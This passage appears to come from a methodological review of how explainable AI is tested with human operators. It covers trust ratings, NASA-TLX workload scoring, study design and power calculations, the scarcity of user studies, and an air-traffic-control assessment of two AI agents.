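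People's confidence in a particular answer is also not enough to tell whether an explanation was informative. In the Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues, people who saw a video of a similar situation got 31% of their unconfident answers right and 60% of their very confident ones. When the explanation was a sentence naming the next action, the figures were 29% and 21%, so the very confident answers were less accurate than guessing.

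Another problem with measuring trust is that more trust is not always better. A designer can still learn from trust ratings by testing the same kind of explanation with a reliable system and a faulty one. If people trust both equally, the explanation isn't helping them tell the two apart.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of ratings with behaviour, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 286 people online to answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and actions, with suggestions from a virtual assistant. One group saw only the suggestions, and seven other groups each also saw one type of explanation. In the main part of the experiment, the assistant was wrong on five of 14 questions. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and the explanations for wrong suggestions supported the wrong answers.

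Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements about how clear and usable the explanations were, for a maximum of 210 points, and filled in a separate questionnaire about trust:

| Explanation | Average rating | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| What would make the second-likeliest answer right | 177 | 64.7 |
| Three similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
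| Relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated the probabilities reliably lower than every other explanation. Only the first type in the table scored reliably higher than no explanation. But the groups did not differ reliably in accuracy, time, trust or how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. With only the ratings, Silva and colleagues would have had a clear ranking of the explanations but would not have known that the type of explanation made little difference to people's answers.

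The group with no explanation also shows how loosely people answer such questionnaires. They averaged 158, well above the midpoint of 120, although most of the statements were about explanations they had never seen.

Participants who gave higher ratings tended to answer more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The data don't establish Silva and colleagues' conclusion that explainability improves performance, because participants saw their running score, and those who were doing well may have rated everything more generously. They also warn that some explanations may increase reliance on wrong advice, but their main results don't show this. The study used everyday questions and no learned control policy, so its ranking may not hold in a boiler room.

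### Measuring workload, time and errors

Hart and Staveland based the NASA-TLX questionnaire on ratings of ten possible sources of workload in 16 experiments, as they describe in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. The experiments included supervisory control and aircraft simulation, which are closer to an operator's work than most of the tasks in this field. The finished questionnaire has six scales. In the original version, each person also compares the scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributes more to what they think of as workload. The number of times a scale wins becomes its weight:

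$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\, r_i$$

Here r is the rating on a scale, from 0 to 100, and w is its weight. An operator's answers after a difficult alarm might be:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
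| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |

The weighted score is 990 divided by 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 50. The same answers can therefore give scores 16 points apart, so comparing studies requires checking which version each one used. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two versions. The plain average was sometimes more sensitive than the weighted score, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive.

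The six ratings are often more useful to a designer than the total. If an explanation raises mental demand and lowers frustration by the same amount, an unweighted average stays the same. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) also relays a warning that a combined score may obscure the cause of the workload.

Hart describes other limits that matter in a control room. An easy task can feel even easier after a flood of alarms, so the order of the test cases needs to vary between people. Watching a quiet screen can produce a very high workload score because boredom is tiring. People can also perform well while working unacceptably hard, which a count of their errors would not show. Because there is no agreed point at which workload becomes too high, a designer can use the questionnaire to find out which of two displays demands more, but not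 to certify that either is safe. The lack of a threshold also makes it hard to design an explanation around the most workload an operator can handle.

Some researchers doubt that NASA-TLX measures a single, well-defined thing. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. In their own experiment with a typical computer task, they found little evidence that NASA-TLX agreed with a newer workload questionnaire or that either was sensitive to the differences they tested. They recommend caution, which seems right for software studies in particular, given the questionnaire's origins.

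Timing is another weakness. Hart describes the questionnaire as suitable during a task or immediately after it, but according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), researchers have given it only afterwards. If an hour is calm except for two frantic minutes, a single rating of the whole hour reveals little about those minutes. *Synthetic TLX* proposes using simulated users to forecast the scores before anyone attempts the task. That might help a designer discard a poor layout early, but operators would still have to test the layout the designer kept.

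Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the Pacman experiment, right and wrong answers took about equally long with three of the four explanations. Right answers took longer with the fourth, a sentence naming the next action, perhaps because people had to work out which goal the action served. A faster decision is an improvement only if errors don't rise, so a study should report errors first and then the time people took to decide correctly. Giving people an unrelated task while they use the explanation, such as noticing a light on another panel, can show how much attention they have left for other work.

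### Designing a fair comparison

If operators with a new display do better than operators without it, the advice may deserve all the credit. Separating the two requires at least three groups, and a fourth is useful:

- operators working alone
- operators with the recommendation only
- operators with the recommendation and the explanation
- operators with the recommendation and an equally long text that gives no reason

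The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of the explanation. If the empty text in the fourth group works as well as the real explanation, operators aren't using the reasons it gives.

Every group that receives advice needs cases where the system makes realistic errors. For the boiler, that means a stuck gauge, a risk estimate that is too low and a reward that undervalues a shutdown. The program should generate the explanation from the faulty system exactly as it would in the plant. If researchers write the explanations themselves, they could end up testing people's resistance to rhetoric by arguing persuasively for a wrong recommendation, or testing a better explanation than operators would get in the plant by revealing the mistake.

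Researchers should report results for easy and hard cases separately. Suppose an explanation raises correct decisions in hard cases from 50% to 65%, but lowers them in easy cases from 95% to 85% because operators start to doubt obvious answers. With equal numbers of each, the average rises from 72.5% to 75%, and a designer who sees only the average will show the explanation every time instead of only in hard cases. Researchers should sort the cases before the main test, using answers from people who won't take part in it. If they sorted the cases afterwards, chance would affect which ones looked hard.

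To make the time pressure realistic, a test should include the alarms, telephone calls and other readings that operators deal with, as well as a countdown. An explanation that helps someone with nothing else to do may hinder someone who has to look away from the gauges to read it. The participants should also be real operators, because students can identify a confusing sentence but can't show whether it adds anything to what someone with thirty years' experience already knows.

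### How many people it takes

Suppose operators make the right decision 70% of the time with the recommendation alone, and an explanation would raise this to 85%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of decisions needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.85 \times 0.15\,\big]}{(0.85 - 0.70)^2} \approx 118$$

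The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test, which allows for the explanation making things worse, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The term in square brackets represents the random variation in the two groups. Halving the expected improvement roughly quadruples the number of operators needed.

These 118 decisions have to be independent, as they would be if 118 people made one each. Twenty decisions by one operator are not independent, because a cautious person is likely to be cautious every time. If m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person, the required number grows by a factor of

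$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each person makes 20 decisions and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so each group needs about 566 decisions from 29 people. Asking for more decisions per person helps less and less. At this correlation, each group needs at least 24 people, however many decisions each person makes.

Testing whether an explanation helps operators catch bad advice requires even more participants. If four of each person's 20 cases contain bad advice, detecting a rise from 70% to 85% in the share caught requires about 48 people per group.

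A study with ten participants, five in each group, is far too small. Their 200 decisions would provide only as much information as about 21 independent decisions per group, giving roughly a 22% chance of detecting the improvement. With 14 participants, the chance is still below 30%. Finding no significant difference in such a study is therefore almost no evidence about whether the explanation works.

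With ten participants, the observed gap would also have to be about 25 percentage points to count as significant, so a study that detected the true 15-point improvement would exaggerate it. The ten-person trial of the power-plant training assistant may have found a real benefit, but it is probably smaller than it looked.

Very small studies are good for finding confusing words and broken displays. They can also compare two versions of an explanation better if each operator uses both, in a varied order, because this removes differences between operators from the comparison. This design doesn't work for training, since operators can't unlearn the first explanation before trying the second.

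Even Silva and colleagues' study, with 286 people, had only about 36 per group. Each person saw five wrong suggestions. Assuming the same correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, a group's decisions on wrong advice gave about as much information as 100 independent ones. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on overreliance.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

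*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed human tests in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the researchers searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" and would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". They note that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be 7%.

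The share of papers with user studies is larger in reinforcement learning, but still small. Saulières counts 55 user studies among 238 papers published up to 2024, or 23%. Towers and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found 16 among 74, or 22%. Saulières also finds that only 55 of the 238 papers compared their explanations with another method from the field, so designers often have no direct evidence for choosing between methods.

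Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used students in place of the pilots, doctors or security experts the explanations were for, and some relied on only two or three experts. Some only asked people a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the system was explainable, and some compared the new explanation with one that contained obvious mistakes. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) also found studies with unclear procedures, unspecified measures and no information about participants' familiarity with AI.

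The most important gap for operators is that researchers have rarely measured whether explanations improve the quality of decisions. Dorsch and Moll (2025) found this in a review of work on explainable reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2025.

### Testing the system as well as the explanation

Operators can understand a system perfectly even when it is a bad one, so the system itself also needs testing. Carvell and colleagues offer a model from air traffic control. They adapted the five-month basic course that the British air traffic service NATS gives its trainees, and used it to assess two AI agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon uses an optimization algorithm to search for efficient routes. Neither uses reinforcement learning, but the assessment works for any agent that can control the simulator.

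Each agent directs traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor watches, grades the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and writes down the reasons for each grade. A separate assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. The agent passes only if it is satisfactory in all of them.

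| Agent and date of test | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The experts' safety grades reflected risks that a count of near misses would not. Neither Falcon nor the improved Hawk ever let two aircraft get too close, but the experts failed both agents on safety because controllers must give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responded late or the wind changed.

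Carvell and colleagues also checked whether the instructors agreed with each other. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, far above chance but not close to perfect agreement. The instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading people.

The assessment leaves out communication and human factors, and nobody grades an explanation or asks a controller to act on one. The same exercises could test explanations if controllers supervised an agent, some with explanations and some without, and had to stop its unsafe instructions. The August version of Hawk would suit this test because instructors have already recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation, so researchers would not need to invent mistakes.
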